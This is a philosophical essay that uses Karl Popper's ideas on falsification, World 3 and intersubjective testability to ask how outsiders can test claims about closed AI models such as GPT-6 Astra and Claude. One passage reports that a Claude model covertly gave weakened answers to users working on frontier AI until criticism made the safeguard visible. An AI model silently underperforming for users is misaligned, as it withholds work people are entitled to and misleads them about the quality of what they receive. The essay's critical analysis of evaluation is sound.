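# Popper's objective knowledge and the public testing of proprietary AI models

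## Background: testing by attempted refutation, and what outsiders see of a commercial AI model

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher, spent much of his career on the difference between science and things that only resemble it. He proposed that a scientific theory is one that a test could show to be false. He also held that knowledge can be objective without anybody being certain of it, or even believing it, so long as someone has stated it in a form that others can criticise and test. (In later work he placed such stated content in what he called World 3, apart from physical things and from states of mind.)

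The companies that build the most capable AI models publish a great deal about how those models behave, including test scores and safety findings, but they withhold much of what a critic would need to check these claims. Whether the claims are objective in Popper's sense depends on what he meant by a test and on which parts of a model outsiders can access.

### Popper on refutation and corroboration

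No number of observed white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the claim also covers swans nobody has observed, but a single black swan refutes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* pairs this stock example with the opposite case, the claim that unicorns exist. Finding one unicorn would prove that claim, but failing to find one in a particular place would not refute it.

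If a theory implies a prediction that turns out false, the theory is false, but a true prediction doesn't prove the theory, since false theories also have many true consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, this asymmetry between verifying and falsifying is the basis of his whole criterion for science. Popper thought that every good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. For example, "All swans are white" means that there is no swan that is not white.

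Popper came to this view in Vienna in 1919. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he recalls describing a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler that did not seem to Popper to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child concerned, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper answered that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that the theory could explain any behaviour. According to the theory, a man who drowns a child suffers from feelings of inferiority and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child suffers from the same feelings and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Such confirmations were easy to find because no behaviour would have counted against the theory.

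Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly shifted away from it. Daylight normally hides those stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by the risk the theory had taken. Almost everyone before Einstein would have expected a different result (classical physics could yield about half the effect, on one theory of light), and a clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory.

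Popper called a theory corroborated when it survives such a test, which must be a serious attempt to refute it. Merely collecting cases that agree with the theory does not count. Corroboration comes in degrees, and it entitles scientists to keep the theory for now, but it does not make the theory true, or even probably true. On Popper's view, all knowledge is conjecture in the sense that the theory we hold might be true but we could never know that it was (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

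An observation that seems to refute a theory can also be mistaken. The black swan might be a white one covered in soot. Popper therefore required that other people be able to check the report. Since checking has to stop somewhere, researchers eventually agree to accept a report for the time being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison of science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles when they will carry the structure, even though they haven't reached firm ground.

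Scientists also don't always know what to blame when a prediction fails. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was off the path predicted by Newton's laws. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper approved because the supposition could itself be tested. He objected to repairs that explain a failure away and predict nothing new, and he accused the later Marxists of making them. When a prediction about an AI model fails, many things could be to blame, because the model reaches its users as one component among several.

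### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can inspect some models more fully than others. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make their main distinction between models whose weights outsiders can inspect and those whose weights they can't.

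A user of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models, sends text and receives text back but can't see the procedure that produces it. The developer of an open-weight model releases the complete weights and enough code for anyone with the hardware to run them. A few developers also release the training data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Michaelov and colleagues give Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of these fully open models.

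| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer only, apart from a general description | Often the developer only | Anyone |
| Weights | Developer only | Anyone | Anyone |
| Training method | Developer only, apart from a general description | Only what the developer chooses to publish | Anyone, with code and checkpoints |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Developer; the public sometimes sees part | Whoever runs the model writes it | Whoever runs the model writes it |
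| Filters on requests and answers | Developer; users may see a notice | Whoever runs the model chooses them | Whoever runs the model chooses them |
| Output | Text, sometimes with a few probabilities | All probabilities and internal states | All probabilities and internal states |

The two right-hand columns apply only if the tester runs the model independently. Someone who tries an open-weight model through another company's chat product is again testing a hidden procedure.

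### From training data to system card

GPT-6 Astra went on the European market on 3 September 2026. The public can read about its training data in a seven-page form that OpenAI completed under the EU's AI Act, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The form offers three size bands for each type of data, and OpenAI ticked the largest for every type: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When asked for the most relevant domain names its crawler had visited, OpenAI instead listed kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals". It also disclosed that the data include ChatGPT users' conversations, subject to their settings, and text generated by its earlier models.

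Anthropic (2026) completed the same form for Claude Opus 5. For its larger models, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The wording hardly changes between releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the following release, Mowshowitz (2026) dismissed the training section in one line as having no meaningful differences from earlier ones. A critic who suspects that the answers to a test were in the training data can search for them if the model is fully open, but has to ask the developer if it is GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

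The developer of a closed model keeps the trained weights private, for reasons that include competition and security. Anthropic, for example, counts protecting weights from theft among its defences against biological misuse. Developers can also keep a model's size secret. *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

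An example from Michaelov and colleagues shows what an outsider loses without the weights. A camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. To test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability the model gives to "leaves", an unusual filling that would work, with the probability it gives to "water", which would not. Anyone can make that comparison with open weights, but a closed model returns only the text it generates. Asking it to state its probabilities does not help much, since nothing guarantees that the figures in its reply match the ones it computed.

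After the first, large round of training, developers train the model further to make it a usable assistant. Anthropic describes the aim as behaviour in line with its "constitution", a document of values that it publishes, but says little about the procedure. Several versions of the model exist along the way, including a "helpful-only" one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, some of the tests for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic had not directly compared that version with the final Mythos 5, but expected the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot test it because they have access to neither version.

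The system prompt comes next. It is text that the provider puts before every conversation, and it can supply facts as well as instructions about behavior. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the prompt of Claude Opus 5 about Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 under US export controls. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended, so Claude's only source for it was this passage. A user who asked about the suspension and got a good answer would have learned something about the prompt and very little about the weights. Anthropic is unusual in publishing any of this text, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

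Filters act on what goes into and comes out of a model, and they can make two products out of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When a filter flags a question to Fable, an older model often answers it. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the usual substitutes as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, so a biologist trying to test Fable 5.2 may be testing Opus 5 instead.

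Anthropic notifies users of its apps when this happens, but for a short time in June 2026 one safeguard worked without notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers when it detected work on building frontier AI, and that users could not tell. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and put the share of affected traffic at about 0.03%. Researchers found the paragraph within hours and objected loudly. The company apologised and made the safeguard visible. The criticism worked quickly, but it relied on Anthropic's own disclosure, and nobody had detected the weakening from the answers themselves.

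The same prompt can also get different answers on different accounts. OpenAI flags some users as potentially high risk, and it trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model refuse those users more readily.

Outsiders reach all this through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and collect the replies. The API is better for testing because it allows thousands of identical requests and some control over settings. But it returns mostly text. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model whose API gives the full set of probabilities, though the original GPT-3's came closer. Access also comes in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and some days later to paying ChatGPT users and API developers, but reserved its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers,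 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Most of the published numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Outsiders can check some of these scores. But in the comparison table on the Claude Fable 5.2 page, Anthropic gives the cybersecurity and protein design scores from Mythos 5.2, which the general public cannot use. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, but the gap is hard to interpret because, according to a footnote, each company's scores come from its own separate tasks.

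The developer gathers results like these in a system card, a long report that it publishes when it releases a model. Outside evaluators contribute, but Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations of Fable 5 itself. Anthropic does correct its cards; two weeks after the release, it added a note to the Fable 5 card that the published scores for one benchmark came from runs that did not yet use the grading change the card described. An outsider with only the card could hardly have found that mistake.

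OpenAI made a more Popperian correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publication, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which look for behaviour at odds with what the developer or user intends. OpenAI now acknowledged that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", just as seeing only white swans does not establish that all swans are white. Popper's remedy would be to let other people look for a black one. But outsiders can search only where the developer gives them access, and when they find something odd they may not know whether the weights, the prompt or a filter produced it. If they see only part of the system, in what sense are the published claims about it objective?

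## World 3: the content of thought as an object of criticism

A sentence in a system card is objective, in one of Popper's two senses, as soon as the developer publishes it, even if it is false and no outsider has tested it, because it has a content that people other than its author can examine. Popper developed this sense from the late 1960s and explained it at length in *Three Worlds* (1978), a lecture at the University of Michigan. The idea is controversial because he concluded that such contents really exist, in addition to the people who think about them and the paper they are printed on.

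### Stones, thoughts and theories

World 1 consists of physical things, such as stones, stars, animals and radiation. World 2 consists of mental states and events, including pains, decisions and perceptions. World 3 consists of the products of the human mind, in which Popper includes languages, myths, scientific theories, symphonies, sculptures, and even aeroplanes and airports.

Many things belong to two worlds at once. Michelangelo's *Dying Slave* belongs to World 1 as a block of marble and to World 3 as a creation of Michelangelo's mind. Popper thought books showed the difference best. Two editions of the Bible may look nothing alike, but they are one book in the World 3 sense if they contain the same sequence of sentences. He called each copy an embodiment of the book. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is embodied in the manuscript, printed scores, performances, recordings and memory traces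 in musicians' brains, but Popper did not identify the symphony with any of them.

He divided knowledge along the same line. Irzik (1995), in *Popper's epistemology and world three*, quotes him as defining subjective knowledge as a state of mind or a disposition to behave in some way, and objective knowledge as "problems, theories, and arguments as such". Persson (2012), in a review of Popper's book *Objective Knowledge*, retells an example of subjective knowledge. If someone asked Popper how many fingers he had on the hand in his pocket, he would say five without hesitating, but if a friend's life depended on the answer, he would take the hand out and count. The higher stakes would make him less sure, but they would not change the statement that he has five fingers, or whether it is true.

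### A thought and its content

Leonardo da Vinci often thought that someone could build a machine that flies like a bird. What went on in his mind was no doubt a little different each time, but the content of the thought was the same. Popper admitted that in this example the content looks like a mere aspect of Leonardo's thinking, so there seems to be no need for a third world.

His second example was Einstein, who worked out the special theory of relativity in 1905. This too happened in one man's mind at a particular time. But the theory had important logical consequences that Einstein had not yet thought of, and it may have others that nobody will ever think of. Later that year he deduced one of them, which Popper writes as M′ − M = E/c². If a body's energy changes by E, its mass changes by E divided by the square of the speed of light. We now know this result as E = mc². Popper supposed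 that it must have surprised Einstein, even though it followed from a theory he had just invented.

Contents also have logical relations with one another, which thought processes do not. Michael Faraday influenced James Clerk Maxwell because reading Faraday's papers helped to cause some of Maxwell's thoughts. The contradiction between Einstein's theory and Newton's is a relation between the theories, not between events in the two men's heads. Truth and falsity are also properties of content, whereas a word like "unshakeable", applied to a belief, describes the believer. An engineer may feel sure that a model will refuse a certain kind of request. A transcript (the full sequence of inputs and outputs in one run) in which the model complied would contradict the engineer's stated claim, but not the feeling of certainty.

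Popper also offered a rough practical test by which content is whatever a good translator tries to keep the same.

### Two arguments for the reality of World 3

One can accept all these distinctions and still deny that there is a World 3. Popper's physicalist friends, who believed that only physical things exist, accused him of hypostatisation, or turning an abstraction into a thing. In their view, scores, discs and performances of the Fifth Symphony exist, as do the traces in people's brains that lead them to say "That's the Fifth", but no symphony exists over and above these. A dualist, who believes in minds as well as matter, would add the experience of listening but would also deny that there is a separate symphony.

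Popper's first argument against both of them starts from the consequences that Einstein did not foresee. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The content of a theory includes everything that follows from it.
2. Some of what follows from special relativity did not occur to Einstein in 1905, and some of it may never occur to anybody.
3. A thought process includes only what somebody actually thinks.
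4. Therefore the content of the theory is more than any thought process, or all of them together.

Numbers are a clearer example. People invented counting, and with it a sequence that never ends. No brain, book or other object can hold the whole sequence, yet mathematicians make discoveries about it. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, though nobody had decided this when they learned to count. Number theorists still have open problems about the same sequence, and Popper compared their position to a mountaineer's in front of Everest.

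I think most readers will grant that a theory has consequences nobody has noticed. It is harder to show that the theory therefore exists as an object. Popper described the theory of relativity as the content of some possible thought processes as well as some actual ones, and a dualist might accept possible thoughts without accepting a further object. Percival (2012), in *Le Néant dans la Pensée contemporaine*, defends World 3 against a similar objection by the philosopher Anthony O'Hear, who held that numbers are inseparable from our rules for calculating with them. Percival replies with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof if arithmetic is consistent. This counts against equating arithmetical truth with what one fixed set of rules can prove, but it doesn't show that numbers exist apart from everything people do with them.

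Grigoriev (2008), in *Objectivity of Knowledge and Autonomy of the Cultural World*, points out a difficulty within Popper's own position. If World 3 already contains every consequence of our theories, it seems fixed and complete, yet Popper insisted that people made it and that it changes. Part of the answer may be that when people create a theory, its consequences come with it. But then E = mc² was in World 3 for some weeks or months before anybody thought of it or wrote it down. Popper accepted this, and even held that such objects can already influence our thinking, which a physicalist will find very hard to believe.

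The second argument uses the physicalist's own idea of what is real. We are most certain that things are real when we can pick them up and drop them, and physicalists extend the word "real" to anything that can affect such things, however small or invisible.

1. Whatever can affect ordinary physical things, directly or indirectly, is real.
2. People have used scientific theories to change the physical world enormously.
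3. Therefore theories affect physical things, and are real.

Popper thought this decisive, but he knew his opponents had an answer. The dualist will say that the atom bomb came from the thinking of Einstein and of later physicists such as Paul Langevin, who, according to Popper, seems to have been the first to suggest that the formula might explain the sun's huge output of energy. The physicalist will give the same history in terms of brain processes and printed papers, and neither of them needs the theory itself as a further cause.

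In reply, Popper agreed that a theory never moves matter directly and that somebody has to understand it first. But he said that the physicists understood the theory's content, and that grasping this content gave them the power to change things. They also worked on the content, deriving consequences and looking for mistakes.

This reply depends heavily on the first argument. People have something further to grasp only if the content goes beyond what they have thought. And because Popper allowed World 3 to act only through minds, the dualist can credit every effect he attributed to a theory to the accompanying mental event instead. It is hard to see what observation could decide between these explanations. Popper said in the lecture that he could not refute either view and was only challenging them.

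He also challenged them with an example from music. It makes sense to say that a performance was marvellous but that few people appreciated it. If a good performance were just one that people enjoy, this would be a contradiction. Popper compared the audience to iron filings, which make a magnet's field visible but are not the field itself, and he added that audiences are not very reliable filings. So, on his view, a quality can be objective even when we can detect it only through fallible human reactions.

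According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper had no interest in arguing over the words "world" and "real", and was content to say that World 3 objects are abstract while their embodiments are concrete. Criticism requires only that two people can discuss the same claim and work out what follows from it, not that a third world exists. Physicalists do this all the time, however they explain it.

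### Criticism by people who had no part in the idea

Popper argued that as long as a thought is only in my head, it is a part of me, and I can't easily criticise it. Once I put it into words, it becomes an object that I and everybody else can look at from outside. This is why he attached so much importance to stating a thought. Adler had not taken that step with his "thousandfold experience", so however rich it may have been, nobody else could search it for a case that did not fit his theory.

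Authors sometimes notice this separation themselves. Persson remarks that our own old writings can seem alien to us, and repeats a story that the composer Joseph Haydn burst into tears at a performance of his *Creation* and said he had not written it.

The critic of an idea need not have had any part in creating it or be cleverer than its author. Popper quoted the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who said he had worked with great men and had never seen a plan that did not gain from the remarks of people with much less understanding than those in charge. These people could improve the plan without access to the great men's minds because they had access to the plan itself. Percival gives the example of an engine design, which other engineers can lay on a table and inspect without knowing anything about the designer. As Grigoriev explains, Popper thought we can judge a hypothesis without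 asking where it came from, since its origins neither support it nor count against it.

Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 was a plan in this sense, since outsiders could criticise it only once the company had described it.

Popper summarised the growth of knowledge in a short schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is the initial problem, TT is a tentative theory proposed to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from the theory, and P₂ is the new problem that results. For Neptune, P₁ was Uranus's deviation from its predicted orbit, and TT was the theory that an unseen planet caused it. Astronomers tried to eliminate error by pointing a telescope at the planet's predicted position, where they might have found nothing. Once they found the planet, they could ask new questions, such as whether its pull accounted for all of the deviation.

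The schema begins with a problem because Popper did not believe science starts from bare observations. Someone needs a question before they know what to observe. The schema does not return to its starting point, since P₂ is usually a problem nobody had in mind at the beginning. Popper likened this process to natural selection, but with one large difference. As Persson puts it, an amoeba dies with its mistake, while a scientist whose theory fails can suggest another. That is possible only because the theory is separate from the scientist.

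In principle anyone can carry out the EE step. In practice, they have to be able to read the theory.

### The unread book and the computer's tables

Popper accepted that if objective knowledge does not need a knower, even a book that nobody reads can contain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that knowledge in the objective sense may be "contained in a book; or stored in a library". Persson explains that an unread book still contains knowledge because someone could read and understand it.

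Percival imagines two books that contradict each other, one in a library in Britain and the other in the United Arab Emirates. Nobody has read both. The first person to do so will discover the contradiction, and it seems wrong to say that they will have created it. The argument is the same as the one about Einstein's unforeseen consequences, but it's easier to accept because both books are already on library shelves.

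Percival also elaborates a thought experiment of Popper's. In one future, a virus wipes all technical knowledge from people's minds but leaves them able to read and, after an antidote, to learn again. In the other, aliens erase every computer and introduce a bug that eats all the books, but leave people's minds unchanged. He guesses that recovery would take five to seven years in the first case and at least 20 to 30 in the second. He is probably right that the second disaster would be worse. But if the people in the first future had also permanently lost the ability to read, their libraries would not help them.

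Persson raises a more awkward problem. Borges imagined a library that contains every possible combination of letters, and therefore every possible book. If a text is knowledge because somebody could read it, does all knowledge already exist in that library? Popper could answer that the library also contains the denial of every claim in it, so as a whole it rules nothing out. He could add that nobody put forward any of its books as the solution to a problem, and his schema begins with a problem. I find this answer reasonable, but it implies that a string of letters isn't enough for knowledge, and that how the text came about matters after all.

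Tables of logarithms are a more realistic test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes them among the texts that make up World 3. The logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. A four-figure table gives 0.3010 for 2, and 10 to the power 0.3010 is very close to 2. Suppose that a computer prints a book of these tables and nobody ever opens it. If the entry for 2 is 0.3100, it is still wrong, because 10 to the power 0.3100 is about 2.04.

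World 3 is supposed to contain the products of the human mind, but no human mind produced the entries in these tables one by one. Judging by his lecture, Popper could still have included them. He counted computer programs among the plans that belong to World 3, and he agreed that computers can work out the consequences of a theory, provided that people built the computers and thought out their programs. The tables would then be unforeseen consequences of something people stated, much as E = mc² was. This is less clear for text from a language model, since nobody wrote out the procedure by which it answers. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) nevertheless extends Popper's idea even to a model's weights.

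Percival goes further and supposes that someone encrypted the computer's book before anybody could read it, then lost the key. The program that produced the tables is encrypted too, and the programmer is dead. The encryption is a one-time pad, which combines the text with a random key of the same length and is impossible to break. Percival says the book still contains knowledge, and would even if the laws of physics ruled out ever deciphering it. He answers the objection that such knowledge would be useless by saying that useless things can still be knowledge. Bernhard Riemann's geometry of 1854 had no practical use until Einstein needed it in the twentieth century.

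I do not think the comparison with Riemann works. Mathematicians could read his geometry all along, and could have found mistakes in it. Nobody can do this with Percival's book, however hard they try, because the encrypted text alone does not determine what the original said. Suppose the method adds a key digit to each digit of the text, dropping any tens, and the first encrypted digit is 7. If the key digit was 4, the original was 3. If it was 5, the original was 2. Every original digit is possible, and the same holds for the whole book. Some key would turn it into a correct table of logarithms, another into a table full of errors, and another into any other string of digits of the same length. The book is a table of logarithms only because of its history, namely which key somebody happened to use, so the encrypted text by itself has no content that a translation could preserve.

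Popper's remarks in 1978 were more cautious than Percival's argument. He said that maps and plans, like books, "are valueless for those who cannot read them", and that World 3 can affect the physical world only after a mind has grasped some part of it. This does not strictly contradict what he said about the unread book. A book can have content yet be of no value to a particular person, who may later learn to read it. Scholars spent years unable to read some of the writing on the Rosetta Stone before they deciphered it. Nobody is sure whether other marks, such as the 16 signs on objects from about 6600 BC at Jiahu in China, are writing.

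A text that no human wrote or read can therefore contain knowledge in Popper's sense, as long as it states something that someone could understand and find to be wrong. I would not count Percival's encrypted book, because Popper introduced World 3 largely to explain how criticism is possible, and no one could criticise that book. Even the readable tables do not improve while no one reads them. Grigoriev comes to doubt that logical rules can guarantee objectivity, and suggests that there is probably no better warrant for it than the integrity of the research community.

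The community that checks a table of logarithms can be very small. One reader with a calculator can find that the entry for 2 is wrong, and anyone who doubts this can repeat the calculation. But a reader who doubts a published claim about how a closed model behaves has to run the model again.

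## Intersubjective testability and the six conditions it requires

Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that scientific statements are objective because different people can test them, a property he called intersubjective testability. This was his first sense of "objective", and the German original of the book came out in 1934, about thirty years before he developed the idea of World 3. Kant had called knowledge objective if anybody with the power of reason could justify it. Popper did not believe that anybody could fully justify a scientific theory, so he asked only that anybody be able to test it.

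Popper also made it a rule that only intersubjectively testable statements may enter science. He thought such rules were like the rules of chess. Someone who ignores them is playing a different game, though not breaking a law of logic. One rule is that testing never ends, so a scientist who declares a statement finally verified has retired from the game. The highest rule is that none of the others may protect a statement from refutation.

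### Reports that can contradict a theory

A theory can fail a test only if somebody can compare it with a report of what happened. Popper called such reports basic statements. Each asserts that an observable event is occurring at a particular place and time, for example that there is a black swan on a certain lake at noon today.

Popper accepted only reports of the form "there is a such-and-such at this place" as test results, because conditional statements are too easy to satisfy. The theory "all swans are white" doesn't imply that there is a swan anywhere. It doesn't even conflict with "all swans are black", since both would be true if there were no swans. It does imply conditionals such as "if there is a swan on this lake, it is white", but a lake with no swans satisfies that too. Popper pointed out in a later footnote that if such conditionals counted as test results, both theories would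 have infinitely many successes, because most of the world contains no swans.

The same reasoning applies to predictions in a laboratory. Let t be a theory, r a description of the set-up and p the prediction:

If t and r together imply p, then "r and not-p" contradicts t.

In Popper's example of an instrument's pointer, r is "there is a pointer at place k" and p is "there is a moving pointer at place k". On its own, not-p means only that no pointer is moving there, which is also true if there is no pointer at all. Together with r, it means that a pointer is at rest there, which is a basic statement that contradicts the theory.

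The event must also be observable. Popper left this word undefined, but said he could refer instead to the position and movement of visible physical objects. He did not want reports about the observer's mind. Two philosophers of the Vienna Circle, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, hoped to test science against "protocol sentences", which record somebody's perceptions. In Neurath's example, a complete protocol records that at 3.17 Otto reported thinking at 3.16 that he had observed a table in the room at 3.15. Popper thought this made testing harder. Other people can look at the table, but to test the rest of the protocol they would have to investigate Otto.

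A basic statement also cannot simply copy an experience. Someone who reports "here is a glass of water" claims much more than they can see, because a liquid is water only if it also freezes, boils and dissolves salt as water does. Other people can therefore test the report further, and it may turn out to be wrong.

### Agreement that anyone can reopen

If every report can be wrong, a test has no obvious stopping point. Popper took this problem from Jakob Friedrich Fries, an early nineteenth-century German philosopher, who saw three options. People can accept some statements without justification, which is dogmatic. They can justify each statement by another one, which never ends. Or they can base their statements directly on perception, the option Fries chose.

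Popper's answer, which underlies his comparison with piles in a swamp, was that investigators stop for the time being at a statement that is easy to test and that they are likely to agree on. He admitted that this is a little dogmatic but thought it harmless, because anyone who doubts the statement can start testing again. If investigators keep testing and still can't agree, they may conclude that the statement was not intersubjectively testable.

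Popper also placed an obligation on people who doubt an experiment. They must put forward a contrary statement, with instructions for testing it, rather than just say they are unconvinced.

Popper compared the whole process to trial by jury. Jurors answer a definite question of fact, such as whether the accused was in the house that night, and the judge then applies the law to their answer. Their agreement does not make the verdict true, and a court can later quash it, but they have to follow rules in reaching it. Popper complained that Neurath let scientists delete any protocol sentence that contradicted their system and gave them no rules for doing so, which would make every system safe from refutation.

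Astronomers went through this process with the far side of the moon. In October 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 3 took the first photographs of it. The photographs were blurred, but Soviet astronomers thought they could see a mountain range, which they named the Soviet Mountains. They had thus accepted the basic statement "There is a mountain range at this place." Sharper photographs from later probes showed only bright streaks on the ground there, so astronomers dropped the statement.

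Popper's account is weakest on the role of experience. He held that seeing a black swan may lead us to accept a report of one but cannot justify it, any more than thumping the table could. A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher, objected that acceptance then looks arbitrary. Why should the astronomers' agreement count for anything if what they saw in the photographs was no reason for it? Popper later conceded that experiences can be reasons, though inconclusive ones. That seems right, and it does little harm to his account, since other people can still test a report that rests on an inconclusive reason.

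### A single event that nobody can repeat

On 14 February 1982, a detector in Blas Cabrera's laboratory at Stanford University registered a sudden jump in current, of the size expected from a magnetic monopole passing through it. A monopole would be a particle with only a north pole or only a south pole, and the standard equations of electromagnetism don't allow for one. Cabrera published the trace. Other physicists built larger detectors, but none has found another convincing event. Nobody knows for certain what caused the jump, and physicists don't regard it as refuting any theory.

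Popper held that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". To refute a theory, scientists need a basic statement that contradicts it, an effect they can reproduce, and a modest general hypothesis that describes the effect. Popper called this a falsifying hypothesis, and it must survive tests of its own. If the effect occurs only once, nobody can vary the circumstances to find out whether the fault lay in the theory or in something else, such as the detector.

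Popper's example of a falsifying hypothesis was that there is a family of white ravens in the zoo at New York. Anyone who doubts this can go there and look, whereas others can do very little to check a report that somebody once saw a white raven in the fog.

The original witness may still have been honest and correct. Popper mentioned the many reports of sea-serpents, on which scientists suspend judgment rather than calling them unfounded. A single strange reply from an AI model that nobody can reproduce is in much the same position.

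Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, object that Popper never spelled out what makes an effect reproducible. They also think a single raven might be enough, because seeing a bird takes no complicated instruments. The zoo example answers part of their objection, since its point is that other people know where to look. But it doesn't settle how often an effect has to recur or how closely the repetitions must match, which matters when the claim is about a rate.

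### Robinson Crusoe's laboratory

Popper (1945) argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that even a careful scientist could not follow his rules working alone. Science is objective, he wrote, because of the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", who may be as biased as anybody else, and not because individual scientists try to be objective.

Popper described two sides of what he called the public character of scientific method. Scientists criticise one another freely, so a researcher who is convinced that a theory is unassailable only challenges colleagues to attack it. They also try to avoid talking at cross-purposes by relying on observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. He contrasted these with religious and aesthetic experiences, which are more private.

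To show what a lone scientist lacks, Popper imagined that Robinson Crusoe had built laboratories and an observatory on his island. Crusoe has unlimited time, writes many papers and reaches exactly the results our own scientists accept. Popper nevertheless called his work "revealed" science, like that of a clairvoyant who dreams a correct physics book. Crusoe has at least done experiments, but nobody else has checked them or noticed the prejudices he brought to them. He has also never had to explain his work to someone who had not done it, which Popper considered the only way to learn to write about it clearly.

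Popper's best evidence comes from astronomers' reaction times. An astronomer who times a star as it crosses a wire in the telescope is always slightly early or late. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed an assistant whose times were about 0.8 seconds later than his own. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared several observers and found that such differences were normal, so their times needed a correction. Crusoe had no second observer to compare himself with, so he could have discovered his own delay only by luck.

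According to Parusniková (2021), in *Karl Popper's Science and Philosophy*, Popper thought people are born with a tendency to expect regularities and to want them confirmed. Alone on the island, Crusoe would also have to fight this tendency with no help from rivals.

Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, retells the story so that Crusoe's work soon becomes no better than soothsaying. Popper's own version is more interesting because Crusoe gets everything right, and it supports a narrower conclusion. Crusoe can retest his theories, find some of his mistakes and be a better scientist than the clairvoyant. But it is an accident if his results are free of the mistakes that only other people would have caught.

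(A passage that Jarvie quotes is about another Crusoe, marooned in early childhood, who grows up clever but invents neither language nor the art of argument. The adult Crusoe brought both with him, and can therefore put his theories on paper.)

### A report in a locked archive

Crusoe's papers, like an unread book, belong to World 3 from the day he writes them, but no one else can test them until a ship arrives. Once the crew take them home, the papers become ordinary scientific papers, even though their text is unchanged.

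Suppose a company's chemist writes a true and well-argued report, and the company locks it in an archive. The report is objective knowledge in the World 3 sense. Unlike Percival's encrypted book, it has content that any chemist with access to the archive could read. But an outsider can't test the report, and may not even know what it claims.

Something like this happened to Henry Cavendish's research on electricity. In the early 1770s he put one metal globe inside another, connected and charged them, and found that the inner globe kept no detectable charge. From this he worked out that the force between electric charges falls off with the square of the distance, or very nearly. He didn't publish it. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, and most physicists first saw Cavendish's account in Maxwell's 1879 edition of his papers. Maxwell and a colleague repeated the experiment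 with better instruments.

Cavendish kept his report private, but Coulomb could still discover and test the law because anyone could study electricity. Only the details of Cavendish's work stayed out of reach. An outsider is much worse off if the thing the report describes is also kept private.

Fresco (2021), in *Objective information, intersubjectivity, and Popper's three worlds*, examines the tension between Popper's two notions of objectivity. If objectivity consists in agreement between people, it needs minds, whereas World 3 was supposed to make knowledge objective without a knower. Fresco writes about information in the sciences of mind and brain, and wants to avoid saying that it exists independently of anyone who could interpret it. He concludes that information can depend on minds and still be objective when people agree on it. He adds that "actualised" information in World 3 has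 to stand in the right relation to World 1, the physical world. If we apply this to the archive, the locked report seems only potentially objective until somebody takes it out and compares it with the physical world.

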